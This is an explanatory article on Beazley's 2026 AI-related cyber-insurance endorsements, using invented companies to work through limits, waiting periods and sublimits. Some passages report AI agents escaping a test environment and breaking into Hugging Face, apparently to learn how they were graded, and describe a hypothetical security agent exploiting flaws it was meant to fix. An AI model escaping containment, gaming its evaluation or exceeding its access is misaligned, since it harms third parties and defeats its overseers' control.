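# Beazley's insurance cover for AI shutdowns and regulatory penalties

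## What Beazley announced, and how the policies work

Beazley is a specialist insurer that grew up in the Lloyd's of London market. Its products include cyber insurance, which covers losses from attacks on, or failures of, a company's computer systems and data. In September 2026 it made two announcements, about a week apart, that changed how this insurance deals with artificial intelligence (AI). In the first, it confirmed that its existing policies apply to events in which AI plays a part. In the second, it offered to cover two kinds of loss that a company can cause itself through its own AI. One is the income lost by switching off an AI system that has started to malfunction. The other is the cost of an investigation, and perhaps of a fine, after a company unintentionally misuses AI.

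Beazley made the first announcement on 17 September, and Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported it the same day. The change applies to Beazley's cyber policies and to its technology errors and omissions (tech E and O) policies, which insure a technology supplier against claims that its product or service failed a customer. Beazley changed the policies through an endorsement, an attached clause that adds, removes or clarifies cover. Beazley calls this one a "clarifying endorsement", according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). The insurance industry calls such wording affirmative AI cover, because it states expressly that the policy covers AI-related losses.

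Beazley said it wanted to give clients certainty. Alessandro Lezzi, its head of cyber risks, told them that the policy protects them against cyber attacks, "AI-driven or otherwise", and that insurance should not add to the general uncertainty about AI. Rosanes (2026), in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, pointed out on the same day that this assurance about attacks left open what happens when a problem comes from a client's own use of AI.

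Beazley took up that question a week later with two further endorsements, which Recamara (2026) reported on 24 September in *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) column described them on 25 September. "AI Voluntary Shutdown", which Beazley bills as an industry first, is for organisations that need to suspend their own malfunctioning AI before it does serious financial and reputational harm. "AI Regulatory Defence & Penalties" is for clients whose unintentional misuse of AI leads to a regulatory investigation or a fine. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) gives the fullest account of both endorsements and quotes Lezzi, who explained them as a response to "AI changing the threat landscape". The phrase suits Beazley's earlier announcement better than this one, since neither new endorsement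 requires anyone to threaten the client.

Beazley had been working on the subject for some months. In late August, Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026) named Beazley, MSIG and QBE among the insurers reviewing their policies. The reviews followed reports from AI developers that their own agents had escaped test environments and broken into other firms.

Zurich Insurance Group has bought Beazley since these announcements. Beazley began about forty years ago as a syndicate, one of the underwriting groups that make up the Lloyd's market. By 2026, as its chair Clive Bannister said in Financier Worldwide's *Zurich acquires Beazley in £8.1bn transaction*, it had become a global specialty insurer and a member of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Zurich's *Recommended Cash Offer for Beazley plc* (2026) announced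 the agreed terms of the takeover on 2 March 2026. The £8.1 billion deal took effect on 1 October, according to Howard (2026), in *Zurich Insurance Completes Acquisition of Beazley, Names New Beazley CEO*. Adrian Cox, Beazley's chief executive, is leaving, and Zurich has named Kristof Terryn to run both Beazley and its own Global Specialty business, subject to regulatory approval.

Beazley launched the AI cover in its last two weeks as an independent company. A change of owner does not alter policies already sold, but Zurich now ultimately decides what Beazley offers when those policies come up for renewal. Zurich may also widen the market for the new cover. Its chief executive, Mario Greco, said that Beazley's underwriters would have immediate access to Zurich's distribution.

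### The parts of a cyber policy

The two additions are hard to understand without knowing the fairly standard parts of an insurance policy. Halden Parcels, an invented courier company with a $5 million cyber policy, serves as an example here, and all its figures are illustrative. Beazley Canada's *2024 2025 Breach Response Policy* (2024) provides a real contract for comparison. The Air Cadet League of Canada bought it for a premium of CAD 18,634.

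| Term | What it means | Halden Parcels (invented) | Beazley Canada, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | The most the policy pays in total | $5 million | CAD 5 million |
| Sublimit | A lower ceiling for one kind of loss, here income lost through a supplier's outage | $500,000 | CAD 100,000 |
| Retention | The part of each loss that the policyholder bears first | $25,000 | CAD 5,000 |
| Waiting period | The hours an interruption must last before lost income counts | 12 hours | 12 hours |

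The central terms of the contract are its insuring clauses. Each one names a kind of loss and an event that must cause it for the insurer to pay. Halden, for example, is paid for lost income only if a named event, such as a security breach, caused it.

Some of these clauses pay for the company's own losses, which insurers call first-party losses. In the Canadian policy, they cover income lost while operations are down, extortion payments and the cost of recovering data. The liability clauses pay when someone else makes a claim against the company, such as when a customer sues over leaked data or a regulator opens proceedings. First-party cover applies only if the policyholder first discovers the event during the policy period, while liability cover depends on when the outsider first makes the claim.

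The clauses in the Canadian policy share a single limit of CAD 5 million, although that figure is printed beside nearly every one. Lawyers' fees for defending a claim come out of the same sum, so a long dispute with a regulator leaves less for everything else. The main exception is help in the first days after a data breach, such as legal advice and letters to the people affected, for which Beazley sets a separate allowance.

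Suppose criminals lock Halden's booking system and stop its business for five days. Halden normally takes in $200,000 a day, but it saves $80,000 a day on fuel and similar expenses during the stoppage. Each lost day therefore costs it $120,000, made up of $20,000 in profit and $100,000 in wages, rent and other bills it still has to pay. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance*, its online guide for clients, describes a business interruption loss in roughly this way, as the profit the client would have made plus the running costs it could not avoid. Sales that come in late do not count as lost. Over five days Halden loses $600,000. It also spends $40,000 on stopgaps to keep some parcels moving and $60,000 on finding out what went wrong, for a total of $700,000. The insurer subtracts the $25,000 retention and pays $675,000.

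The waiting period does not reduce that sum. Under the Canadian wording, once an outage has lasted twelve hours, the insurer pays for losses from the moment the business stopped, for up to 180 days. If the outage lasted ten hours, Halden would lose $50,000 and receive nothing. Under a stricter wording that never covers losses from the first twelve hours, Halden would receive $60,000 less for the five-day stoppage. The length of the waiting period also varies, and British Kendo Association's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), for a much smaller policy, sets it at eight hours.

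Sublimits can matter more than any of this. If the attack had hit the firm that hosts Halden's booking system instead of Halden, the loss would fall under the clause for suppliers' outages. That clause does not cover the cost of the investigation, so $640,000 would count, but the sublimit would cap the payment at $500,000. If the sublimit were 2% of the limit, as the Canadian one is, Halden would collect $100,000.

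Endorsements then adjust these terms. The Canadian policy has twelve. Some remove cover, such as for war or nuclear incidents, and some add a little, such as CAD 50,000 for income lost through bad publicity after a breach. Even a short endorsement can change a policy substantially, because it may replace a definition that several other clauses depend on. An endorsement can also be a trial run for the main policy. For example, when Beazley revised its American cyber policy, it moved several commonly used endorsements into the main text.

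Tech E and O insurance covers the technology's seller. If Halden buys its pricing software from a supplier and the software proves defective, Halden may sue, and the supplier's tech E and O policy is meant to cover that claim. Fenwick, a law firm, describes a similar traditional division, in which cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI systems and tech E and O policies could cover liability for software errors. A company that uses AI and also sells it may well need both policies. The distinction matters for the September announcements because the clarifying endorsement applies to both products, while Insurance Journal and Business Quarter describe the two later additions only as cyber cover.

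### A fault with no attacker

According to Business Quarter, conventional cyber cover has concentrated on malicious attacks, data breaches and ransomware. AI can cause losses without an outside attacker. Applying the clauses of the 2024 Canadian policy to a simple malfunction shows how poorly conventional cover fits such losses.

Suppose Halden's AI pricing system starts quoting business customers half the proper rate over one weekend. Nobody has broken into the system, and it has kept running throughout. Halden notices on Monday, switches the system off, and takes no online bookings for four days while its engineers look for the cause.

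Halden would first claim under the clause for lost income, which requires either a security breach or a system failure. A security breach means that computer security failed to keep out an intruder, malicious code or an attack that floods the system with traffic, and none of that happened. Beazley Canada defines a system failure as "an unintentional and unplanned interruption". There was no interruption over the weekend, and Halden deliberately caused the one that began on Monday. The Canadian policy has an endorsement for voluntary shutdowns, but it applies only when the policyholder shuts down to contain an intrusion or malicious code.

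Beazley's examples of events that may trigger cover include a glitch that unexpectedly takes a retailer's tills offline. Halden would therefore be better insured if its AI crashed than if it kept running and got the prices wrong.

Halden's cover is weaker if it rents the AI, as many companies do. For a policyholder's own losses, the Canadian wording counts only computers that the policyholder operates and either owns or leases, which probably excludes a model running on a provider's machines. If the provider's service went down by accident, Halden would have to claim under the clause for suppliers' outages, which has a much lower limit.

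The Canadian policy may not cover the money Halden lost on the cheap parcels. It excludes trading losses and the value of price discounts beyond the expected amount, and the second exclusion comes close to describing what the system gave away. It also excludes the cost of finding and fixing software errors.

A regulator might also investigate, perhaps because only some customers got the low price. The Canadian policy covers regulatory defence and penalties up to the full CAD 5 million, but only if the proceedings concern a data breach or a security breach. Separate exclusions remove most claims about unfair trade practices or discrimination, the complaints that a faulty pricing or hiring system is likely to provoke.

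The two new endorsements address two of these gaps, the deliberate shutdown and the regulatory investigation that doesn't involve a data breach. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the endorsements would repay Halden for the underpriced parcels or pay its customers if they sued.

### Which terms are public

The published accounts of the two additions to Beazley's cyber policies give their names and general purpose, but no limit or sublimit, retention, waiting period or price. They also leave out which countries the cover is sold in, whether clients get it automatically or have to request and pay for it, and what conditions apply. A client might have to show that it tests its AI systems or keeps a person in charge of them, and it might need Beazley's consent before shutting a system down, as the 2024 shutdown endorsement required. A broker with a client to insure can presumably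 get the policy wording. Until that wording circulates more widely, any statement about how the cover would treat a particular case is an inference from short summaries and older policies.

In April 2026, before the launch, the Financial Times saw draft terms in which Beazley capped what it would pay for AI-related regulatory breaches. Life Insurance International, citing the report, put the cap at roughly 10% of the overall policy value. Beazley replied that the terms were still in development and that no active policy contained them. It is not public whether the September endorsement has the same cap. If it does, Halden could collect at most about $500,000 for an AI investigation and fine under its $5 million policy, while a policyholder with terms like the Canadian ones could draw on the full policy limit for an investigation into stolen data.

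## What it means to confirm that AI is covered

A policy can treat a loss that involves AI in four ways. Its wording can be silent on AI, affirm cover, cap cover as Beazley's April draft does, or exclude it. To compare them, suppose another company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, gets into Halden Parcels' booking system and wipes it. Nobody told the agent to attack. Halden's lost income and recovery costs come to $1 million after its retention, well within its $5 million limit. As before, these figures are illustrative.

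| Wording | What it means | What Halden receives |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, so its ordinary definitions decide | Anything from nothing to $1 million |
| Affirmative | A clause expressly covers the AI loss, up to the full limit | $1 million |
| Capped | A clause expressly covers the AI loss, up to a sublimit, here $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Excluded | A clause removes the AI loss from the policy | Nothing |

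Hinton (2026), in *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill*, reports that the research organisation RAND found that most insurers do not mention AI losses in their filings, and that most Australian cyber policies have no language specific to AI.

Halden may well be covered under silent wording, but it would have to argue that a program that gets past its defences is an intruder like any other. The insurer could answer that the policy's drafters had human intruders in mind. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that silent wording could lead to disputed claims like this in both cyber and E&O insurance.

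About a decade ago, insurers realised that ordinary policies, written without computers in mind, might oblige them to pay for cyber losses they had never priced. They called this problem "silent cyber", and "silent AI" is named after it. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, Lloyd's of London responded in July 2019 by requiring every policy either to exclude losses from a cyber event or to cover them expressly. The requirement applied first to insurance for damage to policyholders' own property, and later to liability insurance and treaty reinsurance, which insurers buy for whole portfolios.

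With AI, each insurer is making its own choice. Daniel Winn, a London broker quoted in Sellers's *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, said that some insurers now affirm AI cover up to the policy's full limit while others cap it, one or two at about £250,000. Winn attributed the caution to a lack of claims data, not to a settled view that the risk is small. A single policy could also affirm cover for AI-written ransomware, cap what it pays for stolen AI access, exclude some other AI loss and leave everything else to the old definitions.

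### What a confirming clause adds

Beazley's clarifying endorsement is affirmative wording that, read literally, adds no cover. Insurance Journal describes it as "expressly addressing AI-related risks already covered within existing cyber cover", and the policy's existing terms continue to apply, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026). If Halden could already claim for a ransomware attack, it can still claim when the criminals used AI to write the ransomware. A weekend of half-price quotes, in which nobody broke in and nothing stopped working, would remain uncovered if the policy did not cover it before.

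A clause like this can still be worth having. An insurer and a client could honestly disagree about whether a policy covers some losses, and a confirming clause can settle part of that disagreement in advance. Business Quarter notes that uncertainty over wording does the most damage after an incident, when the client is already dealing with the disruption and the bills.

The clause also makes it harder for the insurer to change its mind about policies it has already sold. Many cyber insurers accept AI-assisted attacks today because they regard AI as one more tool for criminals. If AI claims became much larger or more frequent, an insurer whose policy doesn't mention AI could argue that its definitions cover only human hackers.

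The practical value of this is less clear. Assured (2026), a London cyber insurance firm, wrote in April that it knew of no cyber claim that an insurer had refused because AI was involved. If so, Beazley has mostly settled a dispute that had not yet arisen. National Law Review also asked whether AI-specific wording changes the terms of cover at all. It probably doesn't for AI-written ransomware, but for the agent that wiped Halden's bookings, clear wording could be worth up to $1 million.

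Confirmation that AI is covered lasts only as long as the policy. Some insurers have filed AI exclusions with American state regulators but have not yet used them. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* warns that this lets the insurers withdraw existing cover at a future renewal, potentially with little notice.

Naming specific risks can also narrow the cover. Ethan Godlieb, another broker in Sellers' article, said that some insurers deliberately avoid very specific wording because a list of named AI risks can suggest that anything missing from it is not covered. Suppose Halden's endorsement named AI-written malware and deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images of real people. Its insurer might then argue that a runaway agent was left out on purpose. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) similarly argue that AI-specific products can open gaps in cover, and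 that older types of insurance already apply to many AI losses, since the injury or data breach is the same whatever caused it. A general phrase such as "whether or not AI was involved" would avoid most of these problems. Beazley has not published the text of its endorsement, so it isn't clear which approach it took.

Some affirmative endorsements add cover as well as confirming it. The cyber insurer Coalition expanded its definition of a security failure or data breach to include an "AI security event", in which AI technology causes a computer system's security to fail. It also extended its cover for fraudulent payments to include instructions that a criminal sends by deepfake. Under Coalition's definition, Halden would have a good claim for its wiped booking system without having to identify a human attacker. The industry calls both Coalition's wording and Beazley's "affirmative", so a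 buyer can't tell from the label whether an endorsement adds cover or only confirms it.

### Whose AI caused the loss

The simplest case for a confirming clause is an attacker who uses AI. Hinton describes a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, which the security company Bitsight found for sale on a restricted cybercrime forum. The buyer sets a budget and lists targets, and an AI agent carries out the attacks. An ordinary cyber policy covers break-ins, including those by a tool like this. Beinsure reports that Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, calls AI an amplifier of existing cyber exposure, which fits this view. Many cyber insurers agree, according to Fenwick.

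Lezzi's assurance about attacks, "AI-driven or otherwise", applies directly to these losses, which are likely to become common. The broker Aon forecasts that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026).

A client's own AI can cause a much wider range of harm than cyber insurance was designed for, including biased or mistaken decisions, copyright infringement and bad professional advice, as Regulation Tomorrow points out. The clarifying endorsement did not settle whether harm from the client's own AI is covered, and Beazley's two later endorsements deal with only part of it.

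Confirming cover gets harder when a company's own AI behaves like a hacker. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a hypothetical company that gives an autonomous system access to its network to find and repair security flaws. Instead, the system exploits a flaw, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. The company's loss is the same as in a hack, but the system had valid credentials and permission to be on the network, so there may have been no unauthorised access when the incident began.

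Halden's insurer could also argue that Halden cannot break into its own network, because the law treats the agent's actions as Halden's. AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, and the law attributes their actions to their owners, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Halden would reply that it had authorised the agent to repair flaws, not to exploit them. Halden's argument seems stronger, but much depends on how the policy defines unauthorised access. A clause that only confirms existing cover doesn't settle the dispute, because Halden must first show that the existing cover includes the event.

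An agent that belongs to someone else can also attack without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents took part, and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes by late August. No one reported any damage, as Rooprai and Saini note, so these incidents have not shown how an insurer would handle a large claim.

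For the victim, the loss looks much like one from an ordinary hack. Whether it is covered depends on what the policy requires, such as a security breach or a malicious act. A company in Hugging Face's position could probably show a security breach as Beazley's 2024 Canadian policy defines it, since the agents clearly got into its systems. A claim would be harder to make under a policy that requires a malicious act. Agents that break into a company to find out how they will be graded cause harm, but it is hard to say whether they act with malice or whether software can.

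This problem was part of the policy reviews that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were conducting in August. Rooprai and Saini, who drew on eight executives and on analysts, reported that companies were asking whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker and who is liable for what it does. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of Armilla AI, which insures AI risks, told Reuters that some losses from agents would "absolutely" fall within cyber policies. According to Cyber Daily, he thought the harder cases were those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. The security agent in Morgan Lewis' example fits both conditions, while the Hugging Face case fits only the first, because it had no conventional attacker but still involved a break-in.

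The insurers have not published a common answer. Beazley announced its clarifying endorsement three weeks after Rooprai and Saini's report. An executive's statement used the phrase "AI-driven" attack, which could naturally include one that no human directed, but a court would look at the contract. Insurance Journal's account of the endorsement mentions cyber criminals who use AI, but not agents acting alone.

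The agent's developer may also lack cover. If the law attributes the agent's actions to the developer, the victim may sue, and the developer would then claim on its own liability insurance. Tech E and O insurance is for claims by customers, but a company attacked by an escaped agent may never have been the developer's customer, so the policy may not cover its claim.

### The April dispute over sublimits

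Five months before Beazley confirmed its AI cover, the Financial Times described a draft cap on regulatory losses that appeared to limit it. According to Life Insurance International, the report's second main example was QBE, which had introduced a sublimit for LLMjacking, the theft of a company's paid access to a large language model. A policy with up to $5 million of cover would pay only about $250,000 for LLMjacking losses.

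LLMjacking usually begins with a stolen API key, a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to an AI provider. The thief runs the model and the provider bills the customer. Hinton reports that Sysdig, the security company that coined the word in 2024, estimated that a victim could face charges of more than $46,000 a day, or more than $100,000 a day for the most capable models. At those rates, the $250,000 cap would cover a little over five days of theft, or two and a half days on the more expensive models. A company might stay under the cap if it watches its bills closely, but not if it waits for the monthly invoice.

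LLMjacking can be costly even if no system stops working and no personal data is stolen, so the victim might find it hard to claim under clauses for lost income or data breaches. Some policies have a more suitable clause. Coalition's service fraud cover, for example, pays when criminals run up charges on a client's cloud or internet services, although a sublimit may apply there too. Hinton suggests that buyers ask whether such a clause names AI services and whether usage charges count as a direct loss.

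Brokers and lawyers who advise policyholders told the Financial Times that insurers could later apply the sublimits more broadly and reduce protection against other AI risks, which worried them more than the stolen access did. The insurers said the sublimits confirmed that their policies include AI risks. QBE said it was "not retreating" from AI and that its changes were meant to add protection for particular new risks without narrowing its core cover. It said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses "continue to fall fully within the core cyber policy".

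Suppose thieves steal Halden's API key, run up $400,000 in charges, and use the AI account to get into Halden's customer records, causing a data breach that costs another $900,000. On QBE's account of its wording, Halden would collect $250,000 towards the charges and the whole $900,000 for the breach, or $1.15 million before the retention. The advisers fear that an insurer could treat the breach as part of the AI loss, in which case Halden would collect only $250,000 in all. Whether they are right depends on how tightly an insurer defines the loss it caps. QBE's public statement is helpful but does not replace that definition.

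Assured took the insurers' side. It thought the Financial Times had cast the change too negatively, since most cyber policies did not explicitly cover LLMjacking and a sublimit at least made it certain that the insurer would pay something. Assured has an interest in the matter. Hinton describes it as a managing general agent, a firm that arranges and often underwrites policies on insurers' behalf, and Assured wrote that QBE had contacted it to explain its position. Its argument could still be right, but it is weakened by Assured's own statement that it knew of no refused claims where AI was involved, "including LLMjacking". If insurers had been paying these claims in full, a cap would reduce what clients receive. It would be an improvement only if insurers would otherwise have refused many of them. The lack of known refusals may mean that there have been few claims so far, but then it isn't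 much evidence that clients were safe before.

Beazley's draft, which it said was not yet in use, could have helped or hurt clients, depending on how broadly the loose term "AI-related" was read. A client with the 2024 Canadian policy would probably receive nothing for an investigation that involved no breach, such as one into a biased hiring system, so even capped cover would be a gain. But if the draft also capped cover for investigations into data breaches in which AI played some part, the same client would be worse off, because it could previously have claimed up to the full limit.

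Life Insurance International applies the figure of roughly 10% to both Beazley's and QBE's sublimits, but QBE's $250,000 is only 5% of $5 million. According to AI Directory's summary of the same Financial Times article, brokers said the caps would often be around 10%. The most likely explanation is that 10% was a typical figure and QBE's example was at the low end. The published summaries don't confirm this, so a buyer would do better to look for the dollar amount in the policy.

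Accounts of Beazley's clarifying endorsement mention no cap, and an insurer would have no reason to lower a limit in an endorsement that only confirmed existing cover. But the absence of a cap can't be confirmed without the endorsement's wording.

### When a cap leaves the client better off

Assured and the policyholders' advisers disagree about what would have happened without the caps. Halden's $1 million loss can be used to compare the two positions. Under the capped wording, Halden receives $500,000. If the insurer either pays in full or pays nothing under silent wording, and the chance of full payment is *p*, Halden receives *p* × $1 million on average. The cap therefore leaves Halden better off only if *p* is below 50%. With QBE's $250,000 sublimit, *p* would have to be below 25%.

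Real disputes are more complicated, which changes the break-even point. If an insurer that contests the claim usually settles for $300,000 instead of paying nothing, silent wording becomes more valuable, and the $500,000 cap is better only when the chance of full payment is below about 29%. If the insurer instead pays all or nothing, but Halden has to spend $100,000 on lawyers whether it wins or loses, the break-even point rises to 60%. Halden might also accept a lower average payment in return for certainty, especially if an unpaid $1 million loss would bankrupt it. That makes sense only if it could survive the $500,000 that the cap leaves unpaid.

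Nobody has published figures for *p*, and it surely differs between kinds of loss. It is probably close to 100% for an AI-assisted ransomware attack, so a cap on such attacks would clearly reduce cover. It could easily be below 25% for an LLMjacking bill under a policy with no service fraud clause, and Assured's argument is a good one in that case.

In the simple version, the break-even chance is the sublimit divided by the loss, so it falls as the loss grows. If Halden lost $500,000 or less, the capped policy would always pay at least as much as the silent one. If it lost $5 million, its entire limit, the silent policy would match the capped one on average with only a one in ten chance of paying in full. A sublimit therefore works best for losses Halden might have absorbed itself, and worst for the very large ones that are the main reason to buy insurance.

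## Paying for a company to switch off its own AI

Beazley's AI Voluntary Shutdown endorsement pays for income lost when a client suspends its own malfunctioning AI "before significant financial and reputational harm occurs", as Insurance Journal puts it. Business Quarter describes the trigger more loosely, as a client having to shut down an AI system because of performance problems.

The looser version would cover more, since a model can perform badly without being broken. Under either version, it seems the client must have needed to stop the system, so a company that simply no longer wanted its chatbot would have no claim.

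The word "before" could exclude shutdowns that come after serious harm has occurred. Halden Parcels, for example, might have acted too late to be covered, because it switched off its pricing system on Monday, after a weekend of half-price quotes. A more sensible policy would require that the shutdown prevent further harm, because companies often discover a fault through the damage it has done. The "and" in "financial and reputational" could also exclude the shutdown of an AI that loses money without harming anyone's reputation. The policy wording would need to be clear on both points.

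### Who or what stopped the system

Suppose a lender runs AI on its own computers to decide which loan applications to approve. If the AI stopped, the lender's cover would depend on the reason. The table shows how Beazley Canada's 2024 policy, which predates the AI endorsement, would apply to several possible reasons.

| What happened | Does the 2024 policy cover the lost income? | Most it would pay |
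|---|---|---|
| Criminals lock the system | Yes, as a security breach | CAD 5 million |
| The system crashes by accident | Yes, as a system failure | CAD 5 million |
| A supplier's system crashes and stops the lender's work | Yes, if the lender has a written contract with the supplier | CAD 100,000 |
| The lender switches the system off to contain an intruder or malicious code | Yes, with Beazley's prior consent | CAD 5 million |
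| A regulator orders the lender to switch it off | Only if the order results from an intrusion or malicious code | CAD 5 million |
| The lender switches it off because the AI is making bad decisions | No | Nothing |

The new endorsement is meant for the case in the last row and probably does not help with the one above it. If a regulator ordered the lender to stop using a faulty model, the shutdown would no longer be voluntary, and under the 2024 wording the order would qualify for cover only if it followed an intrusion or malicious code. A lender that acted on a regulator's warning a day before the formal order might therefore be better insured than one that waited.

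A supplier's outage is also a different event from a bad decision by the AI, even if the same company supplies the model. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM listed the two as separate scenarios in a September report. They said each scenario engages different policies, but did not say which.

### Whether the cover is an industry first

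Beazley covered some voluntary shutdowns well before it announced the AI version. The 2024 Canadian endorsement expands the definition of a security breach to include the client's own decision to turn off its computers. The shutdown then falls under the ordinary clause for lost income and shares that clause's limit.

Even with Beazley's consent, the client may shut down only as much as it needs to limit the loss from the intrusion or malicious code. A company that went offline to escape a denial-of-service attack would not qualify for cover, although the policy counts such an attack as a security breach.

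This cover was not rare or expensive. A Beazley quote for Hednesford Town Council in England, at a premium of £276.45 before tax, included an endorsement called "Voluntary Shutdown Coverage" (Beazley, 2025). By April 2025, Beazley had moved voluntary shutdown into the main business interruption clause of its revised US Breach Response policy.

The "industry first" seems to be cover for a deliberate shutdown in response to a fault with no attacker. Beazley already covered clients for switching off their own computers, but only if there was an attack, and its system failure cover applied only to accidental failures.

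Other insurers' policies could occasionally have covered such a shutdown too. Corvus Insurance has offered cover for an "unintentional or unplanned outage", while Beazley's definition requires an interruption to be both unintentional and unplanned. An emergency shutdown is deliberate but unplanned, so it arguably fits Corvus's phrase. Corvus also requires the outage to result from an administrative error, accidental damage or a computer crime. The lender might therefore have a case if an employee had installed the wrong version of the model, but probably not if the model had gone wrong by itself.

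That is very different from a clause written for this purpose. Beazley's claim to be first looks plausible if it refers to cover designed specifically for shutting down faulty AI, though Insurance Journal repeats the claim without comparing rival policies.

An express clause also removes a risk for the client. Under the Canadian policy's cooperation terms, the client agrees "not to take any action which in any way increases the Insurer's exposure". Switching off a profitable system increases that exposure, at least in the short run. A client with minutes to decide shouldn't have to think about this term, even though an insurer would look foolish for using it against a client that had prevented a much larger loss.

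### From noticing the fault to restoring the service

An analyst at the lender sees that the AI has approved three times the usual share of applicants with recent missed payments. The system is still running, and customers have noticed only that loans are easier to get. The analyst checks a sample by hand, finds many approvals that the lender's rules should have prevented, and calls the head of lending.

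The head of lending now has to decide whether to stop the system, and perhaps whether to call Beazley first. If the AI endorsement requires prior consent, as the 2024 one did, the lender may keep making bad loans until Beazley responds. In its 2025 revision, Beazley promised not to unreasonably withhold any consent the policy requires. That helps with refusals, but slow approval could still be expensive. A clause that let clients act first and notify Beazley within a day or so would suit this kind of fault much better.

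The lender switches the AI off and sends the applications to its staff. It also has to preserve evidence. An outside expert will want the exact version of the model, the data it received and the decisions it made, so they can repeat the faulty run. Engineers under pressure tend to fix things immediately and may overwrite the proof of the malfunction.

The older policy wording could both cover and exclude the cost of this investigation, because it pays reasonable expenses for finding the cause of an interruption but excludes the cost of identifying or correcting software errors. These are separate tasks in a ransomware attack, but they may be the same task when an AI is faulty, and the lender's consultants would probably bill for them together. The AI endorsement needs to specify which term prevails.

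The lender is without its AI for six days. The figures below, including the waiting period, retention and sublimit, are illustrative. They assume that the policy never pays for the first twelve hours.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Profit and continuing costs that the AI supports each day | $100,000 |
| Part that manual work saves, 40% | $40,000 |
| Loss each day | $60,000 |
| Loss over six days | $360,000 |
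| Subtract the first 12 hours | $30,000 |
| Subtract the retention | $50,000 |
| Insured loss before the sublimit | $280,000 |
| Payment, after a $250,000 sublimit | $250,000 |
| Loss that the lender bears | $110,000 |

On these terms, the cover is useful for a fairly narrow range of shutdowns. The lender receives nothing until it has lost $80,000, which takes 32 hours at $60,000 a day. It reaches the sublimit after five and a half days and bears all further losses itself. If retraining the model took thirty days, the lender would lose $1.8 million and recover about 14% of it.

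The type of waiting period does not change the payout on the six-day claim. The Canadian wording pays from the first hour once twelve hours have passed, so the insured loss would be $310,000. Some other wordings subtract the client's loss during the waiting period from its retention, which also gives $310,000 here. The sublimit reduces both figures to $250,000.

Manual work also complicates the claim. The Canadian policy pays only for an "actual interruption" of the client's business, and the lender never stopped lending, so an insurer could argue that the business was only slowed. Corvus avoids this argument in its cover for outsourced providers, which expressly includes partial interruptions and "degradation in service". Without similar wording in the AI endorsement, a lender with a good manual backup could have a weaker claim than one that had to stop lending.

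The backup may also cost money. Beazley's guide for clients counts unusual overtime and substitute services as extra expense if the client paid for them to reduce its loss of income. If overtime cost the lender $5,000 a day, its total loss would rise by $30,000. The lender would bear that too, because the rest of the claim has already used up the sublimit.

Accountants would dispute the $100,000 a day most. Late sales do not count as lost, so if a quarter of the missing borrowers came back the following week, the six-day loss would fall to $270,000. The lender would collect $197,500 and bear $72,500. The lender would also have to show that it would have wanted to lend to the missing borrowers, since the faulty AI had been approving people it should have refused.

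Lenders also earn their money slowly. A borrower who goes elsewhere might have paid interest for three years, but the Canadian policy counts only losses that the client sustains within 180 days of the interruption. Read literally, that clause would exclude most of the interest on the loan. It suits a shop much better, because a shop that can't sell a coat loses the profit the same day.

The last step is to decide when the shutdown should end. The 2024 wording requires the interruption to be "necessary". The lender might be able to return to last month's version of the model on Wednesday, but prefer to keep the system off until Sunday while it tests a repaired one. Its insurer could argue that the extra days were not necessary. The lender could reply that nobody knew on Wednesday whether the old version had the same fault. A plan for returning to an earlier version, written before anything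 went wrong, would help to settle the dispute.

If the lender used the time to install a better model, it would probably have to pay for the improvement itself, because the Canadian policy excludes upgrades beyond the previous standard. It also would not recover income lost from customers who never return, because the policy excludes "loss of market".

### What counts as a malfunction

Most of this assumes that the lender can prove a malfunction. With ordinary software, one wrong answer is often enough, such as a calculator giving 5 as the sum of 2 and 2. But the lender's AI produces estimates. If it puts an applicant's chance of default at 3% and the applicant defaults, the estimate could still have been right. To show that the model is faulty, the lender has to look at many loans together.

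Suppose the AI approves 400 loans with an expected default rate of 3%, and 18 borrowers default instead of the expected 12. Even if every estimate were correct, chance alone would produce 18 or more defaults about 6% of the time. If 4,000 loans produced 180 defaults instead of the expected 120, the default rate would be the same, but chance would almost never produce that result. Both calculations assume that borrowers default independently of one another. In a recession they don't, and the economy may be at fault instead of the model.

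The cover is meant to let the lender switch off its AI early, but the lender's proof gets stronger the longer the AI runs. Loan defaults can take months to appear, so a lender that waited for conclusive figures would already have suffered most of the harm.

Chatbots and other systems that generate text raise a further problem because they can give different answers to the same question, and their developers expect some answers to be wrong. A chatbot that misinforms one customer in a hundred may be working as well as it ever has. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on the job, and reasonable people could disagree.

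A measured threshold would probably be the most workable definition. Before the policy began, the lender and its insurer could agree to call it a malfunction if, for a whole day, the AI approved more than twice the normal share of applicants with recent missed payments. The lender can count approvals the same day, so it wouldn't have to wait for defaults. But this test would catch only the faults somebody thought to measure. The clause could also include any behaviour that a competent operator would reasonably consider unsafe. That would cover more honest claims but give the two sides more to argue about.

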